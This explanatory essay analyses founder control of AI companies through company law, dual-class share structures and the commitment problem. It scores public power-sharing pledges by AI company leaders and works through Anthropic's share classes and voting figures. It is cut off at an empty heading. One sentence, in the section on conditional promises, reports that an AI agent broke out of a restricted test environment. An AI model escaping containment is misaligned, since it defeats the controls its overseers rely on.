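# Founder control of AI companies: how to judge a promise to share power

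## Founder control, and why a promise to give it up is hard to believe

Founder control is the power of a founder, or a small founding group, to decide a company's course. It can rest on votes, board seats, or informal influence. It is common among technology companies, but it raises a particular difficulty in artificial intelligence because leaders of AI companies say publicly that no small group should control the technology, yet they keep most of the power over the companies that build it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November 2026.

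A pledge to share power is a public statement by a founder who controls an AI company that others will gain a say over the company or its technology. How far an outsider should believe the pledge depends partly on company law and partly on a problem that political theorists have long studied.

### Who decides what in a company

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors, which oversees the business and normally appoints the chief executive to run it from day to day. Delaware company law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT). Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders can't order the chief executive to release a product or hold it back, but they do vote on certain major transactions. With some exceptions, the holders of a majority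 of votes may also remove any director, with or without a reason.

So a person with most of the votes can choose the board, and the board chooses the chief executive. If a founder has most of the votes and is also chief executive, the directors who supervise the founder depend on the founder's votes for their seats.

A founder can hold a majority of the votes without owning most of the company. A share class is a type of share with its own voting rights and its own claim on the money, and a company can give one class far more votes than another. Suppose the founder owns every share of a class that carries ten votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one. The founder then has a majority of the votes with just over one eleventh of all shares, or a little over 9%.

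Meta, the owner of Facebook, works this way. The Illinois State Treasurer's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a letter urging other investors to support more disclosure of votes, put founder Mark Zuckerberg's holding at about 61% of the votes and roughly 14% of the economic interest. At the shareholder meeting that May, 342 million ten-vote shares outweighed 1.76 billion one-vote shares by nearly two to one, according to the count Meta (2026) filed afterwards. A proposal against the two-class structure got 26.5% of the vote. The newsletter post *Meta AGM Results* excluded Zuckerberg's shares, on the safe assumption that they were all voted against the proposal, and put support among the remaining votes at 85.2%.

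Meta's directors argued in the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026) that the arrangement lets the board and managers focus on the long term. The argument has some merit. A founder who cannot lose the job over a bad quarter can pay for research that takes ten years, or keep a risky product off the market while rivals sell theirs, but the same protection keeps the founder in charge after making mistakes.

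A founder can also have control with less than half the votes. For its rules on conflicts of interest, the Delaware Code treats a person as a controlling stockholder if they have at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to have as much power as a majority holder. The Code also lets a charter give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and only that class can remove them without cause. A body with no claim on the profits can therefore control the board.

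### What "sharing power" can mean

A leader who promises to share power may be offering access to the technology, a share of the money, or decision rights. The first two are much easier to offer.

Access means that people can use the product, perhaps for free. A share of the money might come as stock, grants or payments from a public fund. A decision right is a recognised power to make, block or reverse a particular decision. Being consulted or receiving a benefit is not a decision right. If people disagree with the founder, users can stop using the product and those who receive payments will keep receiving them, but only someone with a decision right can change what the company does.

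Meta's other shareholders have about 86% of the economic interest but could not pass a proposal about their own voting rights. At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has both an economic stake and control, but its control does not come from the stake. According to Stokel-Walker, the foundation owns 26% of the for-profit company and can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. With the stake alone, it would be a large minority investor.

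Access and power are easy to confuse because people often want both. For example, Dean Ball (2026), of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, argued in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post that gives Ball's own views, that individuals need broad access to their tools and that no single actor or small group should be able to dominate the rest. A company could meet the first aim but fail the second if it gave its best model to everyone on Earth but still decided alone what the model refuses to do and when to withdraw it.

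### Answerable to whom?

"Accountable" needs the same unpacking, since a company can answer to its shareholders, to a stated mission or to the public.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the greatest long-term value for its shareholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors have a wider duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, these directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter.

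This does not make the company accountable to the public. Under the same statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

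A recent case shows how much discretion directors of a public benefit corporation have. MPower Financing, one such company, was short of cash and accepted a rescue that would raise its lenders' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the directors need not pursue the highest price for shareholders above all else, and dismissed the claims. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, read the law as protecting almost any decision by directors who are informed and have no personal stake in it. A public benefit mission permits directors to put something above profit, but largely leaves that choice to them.

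Shifting votes from a founder to investors wouldn't make a company answer to the public either. In the recount by *Meta AGM Results*, the outside shareholders who strongly opposed the two-class structure gave only 32.9% of their votes to a proposal on oversight of AI data use and 13.6% to one on human rights. Their concerns do sometimes match the public's. The Illinois State Treasurer estimated that holders of most of Meta's one-vote shares backed a proposal for a report on child safety at the 2024 meeting, though it failed.

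### The commitment problem

Early on, the founder of an AI company needs researchers to join, investors to provide money, and governments to give the company freedom to operate. A promise to share power later helps win their trust. By the time the promise falls due, the company may already have its staff, revenue and technology, so the founder would be giving up power for little in return. People can foresee this, so even a sincere founder has trouble convincing them. A credible commitment is a promise that outsiders have reason to believe because breaking it later would be impossible or would leave the person who made it worse off than keeping it.

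Some invented numbers make the condition exact. Say that breaking the promise would gain the founder G = 4, in whatever mixture of money and freedom of action the founder cares about. If somebody catches the breach and holds the founder to the promise, the founder loses L = 6, which includes any part of the gain that a court or board takes back. Call the chance of that happening p. A founder who breaks the promise collects 4 and expects to lose p × 6, so keeping it is the better choice only if

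p × L > G

which here means that p must exceed 4/6, or two thirds. At p = 0.5 the founder comes out ahead by 1 on average and breaks the promise. At p = 0.8 the founder would lose 0.8 on average and keeps it.

The calculation leaves out conscience, and some people do keep promises against their own interests. But outsiders can't measure a person's conscience, and whoever made the promise may no longer be in charge when the time comes to keep it.

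A two-thirds chance of enforcement is hard to reach. A breach has to be recognisable, someone has to notice it, and that person or body needs both the power and the willingness to act. If each of these four steps has a 90% chance once the one before it has succeeded, the chance of all four is about 66%, just short of two thirds. If L is smaller than G, no probability of enforcement is high enough. G also tends to grow with the company, so a penalty that would have deterred the founder of a small laboratory may be trivial compared with control of a very valuable one.

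Each question an outsider can ask about a pledge bears on one or more of the three quantities.

| Question | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| What exactly did the leader promise, and by when? | p, because nobody can enforce a breach that nobody can identify |
| Who can outvote the founder? | p, and L if those people can also take the company away |
| Could the board really remove the chief executive? | p and L; a power too costly to use deters little |
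| Can the founder lawfully cancel or rewrite the promise? | p, which falls towards zero if so |
| Who has standing, the legal right to bring the claim to court? | p |
| Does the public have a vote of its own? | p, by adding an enforcer whose interests differ from investors' |
| What happened at earlier deadlines? | Evidence about p, and about how much reputation the founder still has to lose, which is part of L |
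| What has the founder already handed over? | G, since there is less left to gain by going back on the promise |

### What the theory of constitutions adds

Kings had trouble making believable promises to their lenders. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes a loan that James I raised in London in 1617, for one year at 10%. At the end of the year the king paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown later cut the rate to 8% and did not repay the loan until 1628.

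A ruler can try to earn trust through a long record of good behavior, or can accept rules that make cheating impossible. North and Weingast found that rulers had very rarely earned trust through good behavior alone. A king who wants future loans has a reason to repay his current one, but he cares little about future loans when he is facing defeat in war. A founder under pressure may likewise give less weight to a distant penalty. In the calculation above, if the founder counts the penalty of 6 at 60% of its size because it is several years away, it falls to 3.6, which is less than the gain of 4 even if enforcement is certain.

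After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans. Parliament gained the right to audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. In the example's terms, these changes raised p. The Crown's opponents had dethroned two kings within living memory, so L was large. Parliament also agreed to supply enough tax revenue to run the government, which lowered G by removing much of the reason to cheat. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, and North and Weingast take the lenders' new willingness as evidence that they believed the Crown. The Crown also wanted far more money than before, because England was at war with France for most of those years, but the earlier Stuarts had wanted money too and had not found willing lenders.

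*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) examines the choice between giving people benefits and giving them votes. In the paper's model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can occasionally threaten revolution. The elite can buy peace with transfers while the threat lasts, but the poor know the transfers will stop once it passes. They therefore have little reason to believe a promise of continued transfers from an elite that keeps power, whereas the vote changes who sets taxes from then on. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform in 1831, was open about his motive, saying "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

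Oddly, an elite that faces frequent threats can avoid extending the vote. Its promises to pay are believable because the next threat will soon force it to pay again. When threats are rare, its promises are weak. Public anger after a company scandal is usually a rare threat, so an advisory council set up during a scandal deserves some suspicion.

Two of the model's assumptions matter for companies. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back, though their own history includes France, where new restrictions in 1850 stripped 2.8 million men of it. In their model, extending the vote also has no value as a commitment if the poor still fall short of a majority. A minority of board seats seems to have no value as a commitment either, unless it comes with a veto over some particular decision, which the model leaves out. They accept that changed values, rivalry within the elite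 and pressure from the middle class probably played a part alongside fear. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), setting out the work behind that year's economics prize, named the commitment problem as a reason why inefficient institutions often persist.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, gives a selfish reason for a leader to accept a check on their power voluntarily. A leader needs captains to win a battle for power but can do without most of them afterwards, until the next challenger arrives. Captains who expect to go unpaid won't fight. Myerson compares three kinds of leader. An absolute leader's captains cannot communicate with each other. Under a leader with a "weak court", captains learn of any cheating and refuse to fight next time. A leader with a "strong court" can be deposed by it at once.

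In Myerson's numerical example, each rival ends up with 30 captains, who together receive 83% of the revenue. Paying them as promised is worth 100 to a ruler at peace, while cheating them all and keeping everything until the next challenge is worth 360. Under a weak court the ruler would therefore cheat, and because the captains foresee this, none of them join. A strong court cuts the value of cheating to zero. Against rivals with 30 captains each, leaders can raise an army only if their supporters can remove them. By analogy, founders who accept a body with the power to dismiss them would attract people and money they otherwise couldn't.

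### Where a company differs from a kingdom

A founder can make a binding promise more easily than the leader Myerson describes, who has no outside authority to enforce a bargain. Courts and legislatures can hold a company to a charter or a contract, so a founder who wants to be bound can use either one, provided somebody has the right to sue.

Shareholders and employees can also leave, by selling their stock or taking another job, which a subject of James I could not easily do. This option protects them even when promises fail, but it does nothing for a member of the public who never bought a share or signed a contract and still has to live with what the company builds.

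The more serious problem is that the historical bargains were mostly with powerful insiders rather than the public. Parliament in 1688 represented people with wealth. Myerson says the essential contract is between a leader and active supporters, not the general population. For an AI company, the supporters are investors and key staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, pressure from those two groups brought him back within days. They acted much like a court in Myerson's sense, and they used their power on the leader's behalf. A founder could keep every promise to such people and none to the public. Only Acemoglu and Robinson's theory concerns outsiders with no role in the regime, and those outsiders could threaten revolution.

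Each theory also depends on the leader needing other people again, such as lenders to fund the next war, captains to fight the next challenger, or a populace that stays quiet. Ball argues that AI may free governments from this need, because they could become able to project force and collect revenue without the cooperation of many people. Ball's argument about governments also applies to a company whose own systems do more and more of its work. Its staff would have less leverage, and a promise that depended on the founder needing their goodwill would weaken as the technology improved.

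## Turning a founder's pledge into a claim that can be checked

To test a pledge, an outsider first has to work out what the leader promised. Public statements about AI often make this difficult. For example, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says the company does not want "power concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". It is hard to think of anything OpenAI could do that would plainly break that pledge.

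### Six questions

A pledge becomes checkable once somebody can rewrite it as answers to six questions:

1. Who gives up power?
2. Which decision right do they give up?
3. Who receives it?
4. By what date, or after what event?
5. What proof will outsiders see?
6. Who can take it back?

Suppose a founder declares that no one person should control the company. That doesn't answer any of the six questions. Suppose the founder instead announces that on 1 July 2028 every ten-vote share will become a one-vote share, under a charter term that only the other shareholders can change. The founder would be handing the power to choose the directors to the other shareholders, on a fixed date, and couldn't reverse the change alone. The next day, anyone could check whether the founder had kept the promise by looking at the charter on file with the state of Delaware.

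Working from the leader's own words helps, because paraphrases tend to make a promise firmer than it was. An answer should count only if a supporter and a critic of the company would agree on whether the leader had done what it describes. If the wording suggests an answer but leaves room for argument, "partly" is the fair mark. A missing answer means that outsiders couldn't tell whether the leader was lying, but it isn't evidence of a lie.

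### An elected board

Sam Altman made his most ambitious pledge in 2016, when OpenAI was a young nonprofit. He told the *New Yorker* that it was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to choose the members of a new governance board. Marcus's *Sam Altman, then and now* quotes the rest of the remark, in which Altman said, more crudely, that if he weren't involved he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. He seems to have taken the problem seriously. According to *The New Atlantis*, he had been reading James Madison's notes on the convention that drafted the US constitution, for guidance on how the world might govern AI.

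Unlike Altman's later statements discussed below, the remark offers the public a vote. But he said only that OpenAI was planning a way to hold elections. He didn't say what the board would decide, whether OpenAI would have to obey it, or when anyone would vote. Ten years later OpenAI has held no such election, and Marcus asks what happened to the wide swaths of the world. Because Altman set no deadline, he could always answer that OpenAI is still planning.

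The intended recipient of the power then changed. In 2017 Altman said that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole", but humanity as a whole cannot take part in board meetings or sue to hold the company to account. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman's statement in its case for nonprofit control of OpenAI.

By 2023 Altman had governments in mind. In an exchange reproduced by The New Atlantis, ABC's Rebecca Jarvis asked him who should put guardrails on ChatGPT, and he replied "Society should". He suggested that representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions write a document on what AI systems should do, shouldn't do and must never touch, which developers would then follow. This describes a decision right far better than his 2016 remark did, because the body has a defined job. But Altman offered it only as a vision, "one way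 of many", and governments would have had to act first. He took a similar position in a joint statement with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they wanted the public to set the limits and goals of very powerful systems democratically, with users having "a lot of control" within those limits.

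### Stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It said it would work out the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

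This is a much stronger promise than the 2016 remark. OpenAI is clearly the party that would give up its freedom to keep racing, and the promise takes effect when a described event occurs. Keeping it would also be a major sacrifice for OpenAI.

The trigger is the problem because it depends on several judgements. Somebody has to decide whether the rival has the right values, takes enough care over safety, is ahead of OpenAI and is likely to succeed soon. The Charter names nobody to do this, so presumably OpenAI would. Suppose three well-informed forecasters put the rival's chance of building AGI within two years at 40%, 55% and 70%. The two higher estimates would trigger the promise, but OpenAI could rely on the 40% estimate to argue that it hadn't been triggered.

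OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how it rates a rival's values. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reported that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in an April 2026 memo that Anthropic had built its story on fear, restriction and the belief that "a small group of elites should control AI". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied publicly that OpenAI's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic. An executive who describes the company's main competitor this way is unlikely to readily certify it as value-aligned.

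Even if OpenAI kept the promise, power might end up in fewer hands, because one project would have the resources of two. That could make the final stretch of development safer, which was the purpose. But the Charter has no term on who would govern the combined effort, only a general commitment to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

It is unclear whether OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise still stands. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, reported that the company's 2025 restructuring preserved the Charter, including this promise. In April 2026, Altman published new principles that omitted it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The omission alone doesn't cancel the promise, but an outsider who reads both documents can't tell whether OpenAI still considers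 itself bound, because the sixth question is unanswered.

### The trouble with "AGI" as a trigger

OpenAI once used AGI as a trigger in a commercial contract too. Microsoft, a major investor, would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the definition changed. When the two companies announced their partnership in 2019, the only public definition was the one in the Charter. Under an agreement they made in 2023, which the press uncovered a year later, AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical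 progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

When a partner's money depended on the meaning of "AGI", the companies set a numerical threshold for it and later agreed to have a third party judge whether AGI had been reached. The Charter's promise to everyone else has no threshold and no outside judge. The $100 billion test also shows that a precise trigger can be a bad one, because a company might earn that much from systems well short of the Charter's definition, or build systems that meet the definition and earn less.

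### The ring and the principles

Altman wrote about power again in April 2026, on his personal blog. In a passage that Desmarais quotes, he said AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He was alluding to the magic ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over others and corrupts them. His answer was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring".

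Those are two different aims. Sharing the technology means offering access to it, while making sure that no one has the ring would mean giving up decision rights. According to Platformer, Altman also wrote that month that "it is important that the democratic process remains more powerful than companies". That statement does concern control, but it describes how the world should be and doesn't commit OpenAI to anything specific.

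Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, was more definite. He wrote on 26 April that OpenAI would resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". Besides giving everyone access, the company had to ensure that "key decisions about AI are made via democratic processes" and "not just made by AI labs". This offers decision rights, but a reader cannot tell which decisions are "key". They might include the date of the next release, or the list of things a model refuses to do, or neither. "Not just" also leaves the labs an unspecified share of the decisions.

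Passive verbs are a warning sign in these documents because they can leave out who will act. The decisions Altman describes "are made via democratic processes", but he does not say who will transfer them to those processes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", also without saying who will hand it over. To answer the first of the six questions, the reader has to look for this missing actor.

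OpenAI's wording has also become less binding since 2018. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote "we commit to stop competing". In the new principles, Altman wrote "we expect there will be periods" when OpenAI must work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. This is a forecast, so OpenAI could go ahead without pausing and not break a promise.

On the sixth question, though, *Our principles* is clearer than the Charter. Altman kept the right to change OpenAI's positions as it learns more, and promised to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. OpenAI can therefore take the pledge back, provided it tells people. He gave the example of a future period in which OpenAI might trade some of its users' "empowerment" for more "resilience".

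Press reaction focused on what Altman left out. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* noted that he did not present a range of competing providers as an alternative to concentrated power. He wrote instead about users equipped with AGI, which would let OpenAI remain a central supplier while describing itself as a force for decentralization. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) suggested that the commitment could be a reaction to political pressure and looming regulation. That may be right, but the wording matters more here than the motive, because a precise promise, even one made under pressure, is easier to hold someone to than a vague one.

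Later statements that year added little detail. In June, Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published a plan for making AI benefit everyone. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* described it as arguing for giving billions of people access but lacking a detailed roadmap. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears*, Altman said in an August interview, "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future".

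### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, the company's president. It proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

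This proposal comes closer than the earlier statements to describing proof. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2, and lower is better. Outsiders could in principle compare these scores across developers. But Altman and Brockman did not say what score should count as the first limit. They tied it to whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal also has no timetable, and Constantin found nothing on who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

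The statement also concerns a different kind of control: Altman and Brockman want people to stay in control of AI. That goal would be met even if a single chief executive commanded an obedient superintelligence. They also say that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But they don't name an institution through which society would decide.

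### Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk

Amodei told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he supports regulation partly because he is deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI. When asked who had elected him and Altman, he said no one had. He described the problem frankly but did not offer to give anything up. He wants the state to share in these decisions, and Wheatley calls him one of the industry's biggest advocates of government regulation.

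Amodei has since promised delays of stated length. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced two delays at Anthropic. The company had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could check both, but neither promise gives anyone outside the company a say in what it does once the delay ends.

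Mark Zuckerberg's open letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, argued that releasing models openly would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Meta was then publishing the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that others could run and alter them. These releases do well on the six questions. Meta gave up control over how people used each released model, almost anyone could download it, the files themselves proved that Meta had released it, and Meta could not recall the copies. But the releases did not commit Meta to publishing its next model. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source, and the company he controls still made that choice.

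Elon Musk was the most exact of the four, but he was asking for power rather than offering to give it up, so the table below leaves him out. In January 2024 he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, which he described as enough to be influential but not so much that others couldn't overturn him. Otherwise, he would prefer to build products outside Tesla. Outsiders can use that ceiling to judge his share of the votes at his other companies.

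| Statement | Who gives up power? | Which decision right? | To whom? | By when? | Proof? | Who can take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, elected board (2016) | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| OpenAI Charter, stop-and-assist (2018) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Altman, ring post (April 2026) | No | No | No, access only | No | No | No |
| Altman, *Our principles* (April 2026) | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes, OpenAI |
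| Altman and Brockman, limits (November 2026) | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Amodei, *60 Minutes* (2025) | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Zuckerberg, open models (2024) | Yes | Yes, over released models | Yes | Yes, on release | Yes | Nobody for released models; Meta for later ones |

Zuckerberg scores highest, although he has a majority of Meta's votes. The table measures only how easily an outsider could check each pledge, so a promise to share little power can still score well.

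### Promises that wait for somebody else

Altman and Brockman's limits depend on other developers agreeing to them. That condition has some merit, because a careful company that stops alone loses ground, perhaps to a careless one, and the world may be no safer. OpenAI gave this as its reason for wanting shared rules.

But the condition also lets any rival release the company from its promise by refusing to sign. Suppose the limits apply only if five developers all sign, and each has an independent 80% chance of signing. The limits then have about a 33% chance of ever applying. An outsider should therefore ask what the company will do in the meantime. OpenAI had a partial answer, which counts in its favor. It reported that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent broke out of a restricted test environment. OpenAI said the halt came "at a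 real competitive cost", but it did not promise to do the same next time.

Other pledges depend on governments to act. *Our principles* suggests that governments may need to consider new economic models, and the 2023 sketch relied on them to write the rules. A founder can reasonably say that a company has no power to pass laws and shouldn't want any. The New Atlantis raised a sharper concern, that Altman was putting himself in a position "to decide who will get to decide". A company that designs its own democratic overseer has already made that choice, which is the most important one.

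A company can still make promises about its own conduct. It could promise to hold back a model until a named regulator had examined it, or to support a particular bill. Platformer compared Altman's praise of the democratic process with OpenAI's lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for advanced AI, and its efforts to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Opposing a bill is an ordinary part of democracy, and a company may have good objections to it. But if a leader says that governments should decide and never names a rule the company would accept, the pledge doesn't require the company to give anything up.

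### When a general promise is good enough

Altman has a fair reply to some of this. In 2016 nobody knew what OpenAI would build or which decisions would matter, so a detailed promise could have tied it to the wrong thing. In *Our principles*, for example, he says OpenAI's worry about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, was misplaced. If OpenAI had promised to hold a world election on every such release, it would have gone to enormous trouble over a harmless model. The public faces the same difficulty, because people can't deliberate well about a problem they haven't yet seen, as The New Atlantis argued. This makes democracies bad at regulating new technologies.

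This defence works for a young organization but weakens as the organization grows. OpenAI now decides what to release and what its models may do, so uncertainty about the future no longer explains why it can't say who else takes part in those decisions. It has also written exact terms into its contracts with Microsoft, including a profit figure, an expert panel and expiry dates in 2030 and 2032. After ten years it has given the public only principles, probably because the public, unlike Microsoft, couldn't insist on exact terms.

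Putting off the details also makes a promise less reliable. Under the Charter, OpenAI would settle the specifics of stop-and-assist in case-by-case agreements, which in practice means when a rival is already close to AGI. OpenAI would then have the most to lose by keeping the promise and the strongest reason to find that the rival didn't qualify. It could have chosen who would decide whether a rival qualified in 2018, when it had less to lose.

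The November 2026 proposal deserves more patience, because OpenAI presented it as a starting point and other developers would have to agree on any number. But a leader who can't yet name the limit can still say when the company will publish one and what it will do alone if the others refuse. If OpenAI has done neither by the end of 2027, the newness of the idea will be a weak excuse.

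## Reading share classes and board seats to see who can outvote a founder

However vague a founder's pledge is, the company's charter has to be exact about votes, because somebody has to count them. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first publish a prospectus, which describes the charter in detail. Once listed, it reports its largest holders every year in a proxy statement. With these documents, an outsider can work out who could outvote the founder in four steps:

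1. List the share classes and what each one votes on.
2. Compare each holder's share of the votes with its share of the money.
3. Write down who elects each director and who can remove them.
4. Find out what would end the arrangement, and who could change it.

Anthropic is a good worked example because its structure is new and unusually complicated. Its draft prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came out on 26 October, and the final version followed in November.

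### Five classes of share

The S-1 describes five classes of common stock. Two carry a claim on the profits, and the other three exist only to carry votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote on general matters | Claim on profits | Special power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | Yes | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes | None |
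| F | The Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% | No | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic (one share) | None | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | No | Votes on certain limited matters |

The letter in a share class's name has no fixed meaning, so a reader has to check each company's terms. OpenAI's Class N shares carry the power to appoint its directors, while Anthropic's Class N shares have no vote on general matters.

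Anthropic's Class N shares show that a large investment can carry little voting power. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the final prospectus, that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%. Neither can vote those shares on general matters. Seven technology companies, most of them Anthropic's suppliers, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering. Suppliers also have leverage through their contracts, which a table of share classes won't show. These contracts set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, though Zinner notes that this isn't evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

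The Class F share is the most unusual. A normal founder's share has a fixed number of votes, usually ten, so the founder's percentage shrinks when the company issues new stock. The votes of the Class F share adjust instead. If the Class A shares have A votes in total, the number of Class F votes, F, must satisfy

F ÷ (F + A) = 0.501

which makes F about 1.004 × A. There are roughly 12 billion Class A shares, on an estimate explained below, so the Founder LLC's single share casts about 12 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, that one share would gain about a billion votes too.

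Sales by the business partners wouldn't weaken the Founder LLC's control. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake, there would be many more voting shares, and each existing Class A share would carry a smaller fraction of the vote, but the Founder LLC would still have 50.1% of the vote.

### How much of the company the founders own

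Anthropic's IPO priced at $83 a share, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*), which implies about 18 billion shares. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together they own about 1.68 billion shares, or roughly 9.3% of the company, worth about $139 billion at the offer price.

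Dario Amodei owns about 1.3% of Anthropic, based on the share count in the filing. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters story, had put his stake at about 2%. That figure came second-hand from one unnamed person, so the filing is more reliable.

The founders have more than 50.1% of the votes because they also vote their own Class A shares. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million Class N shares, together own about a third of the stock. That leaves about 12 billion Class A shares, of which the founders own around 14%. All Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so the founders' shares add about 7 points, for a total of roughly 57%.

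Each Anthropic co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. That is a lot of money, but giving it away would barely change who makes the company's decisions.

| | Now | After giving away 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' Class A shares | 1.68 billion | 336 million |
| Share of the company's value | 9.3% | 1.9% |
| Share of general votes | about 57% | about 51.5% |

Lichtenberg notes that a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over the controlling vote. A founder may even keep the votes attached to donated shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

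The same gift would end Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta. His voting majority comes from ten-vote shares that make up about 14% of the stock. If the shares he gave away became ordinary one-vote shares, he would lose his majority after giving away a little over a third of his ten-vote shares. Giving away 80% would leave him with about 22% of the votes. In 2016 Facebook, as Meta was then called, proposed a new class of non-voting shares that would have let him give away most of his fortune and keep control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before the trial.

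Anthropic created its Class F share before it had any public shareholders, so those who bought in November knew the terms. Anthropic had warned them in its S-1 that Class A votes would rarely change any result, including the election of directors. Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing holders had sold 1.127 billion shares. At $83 each, the buyers paid about $93.5 billion for 6% of the company and between 4% and 5% of the general vote.

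### When the founders disagree

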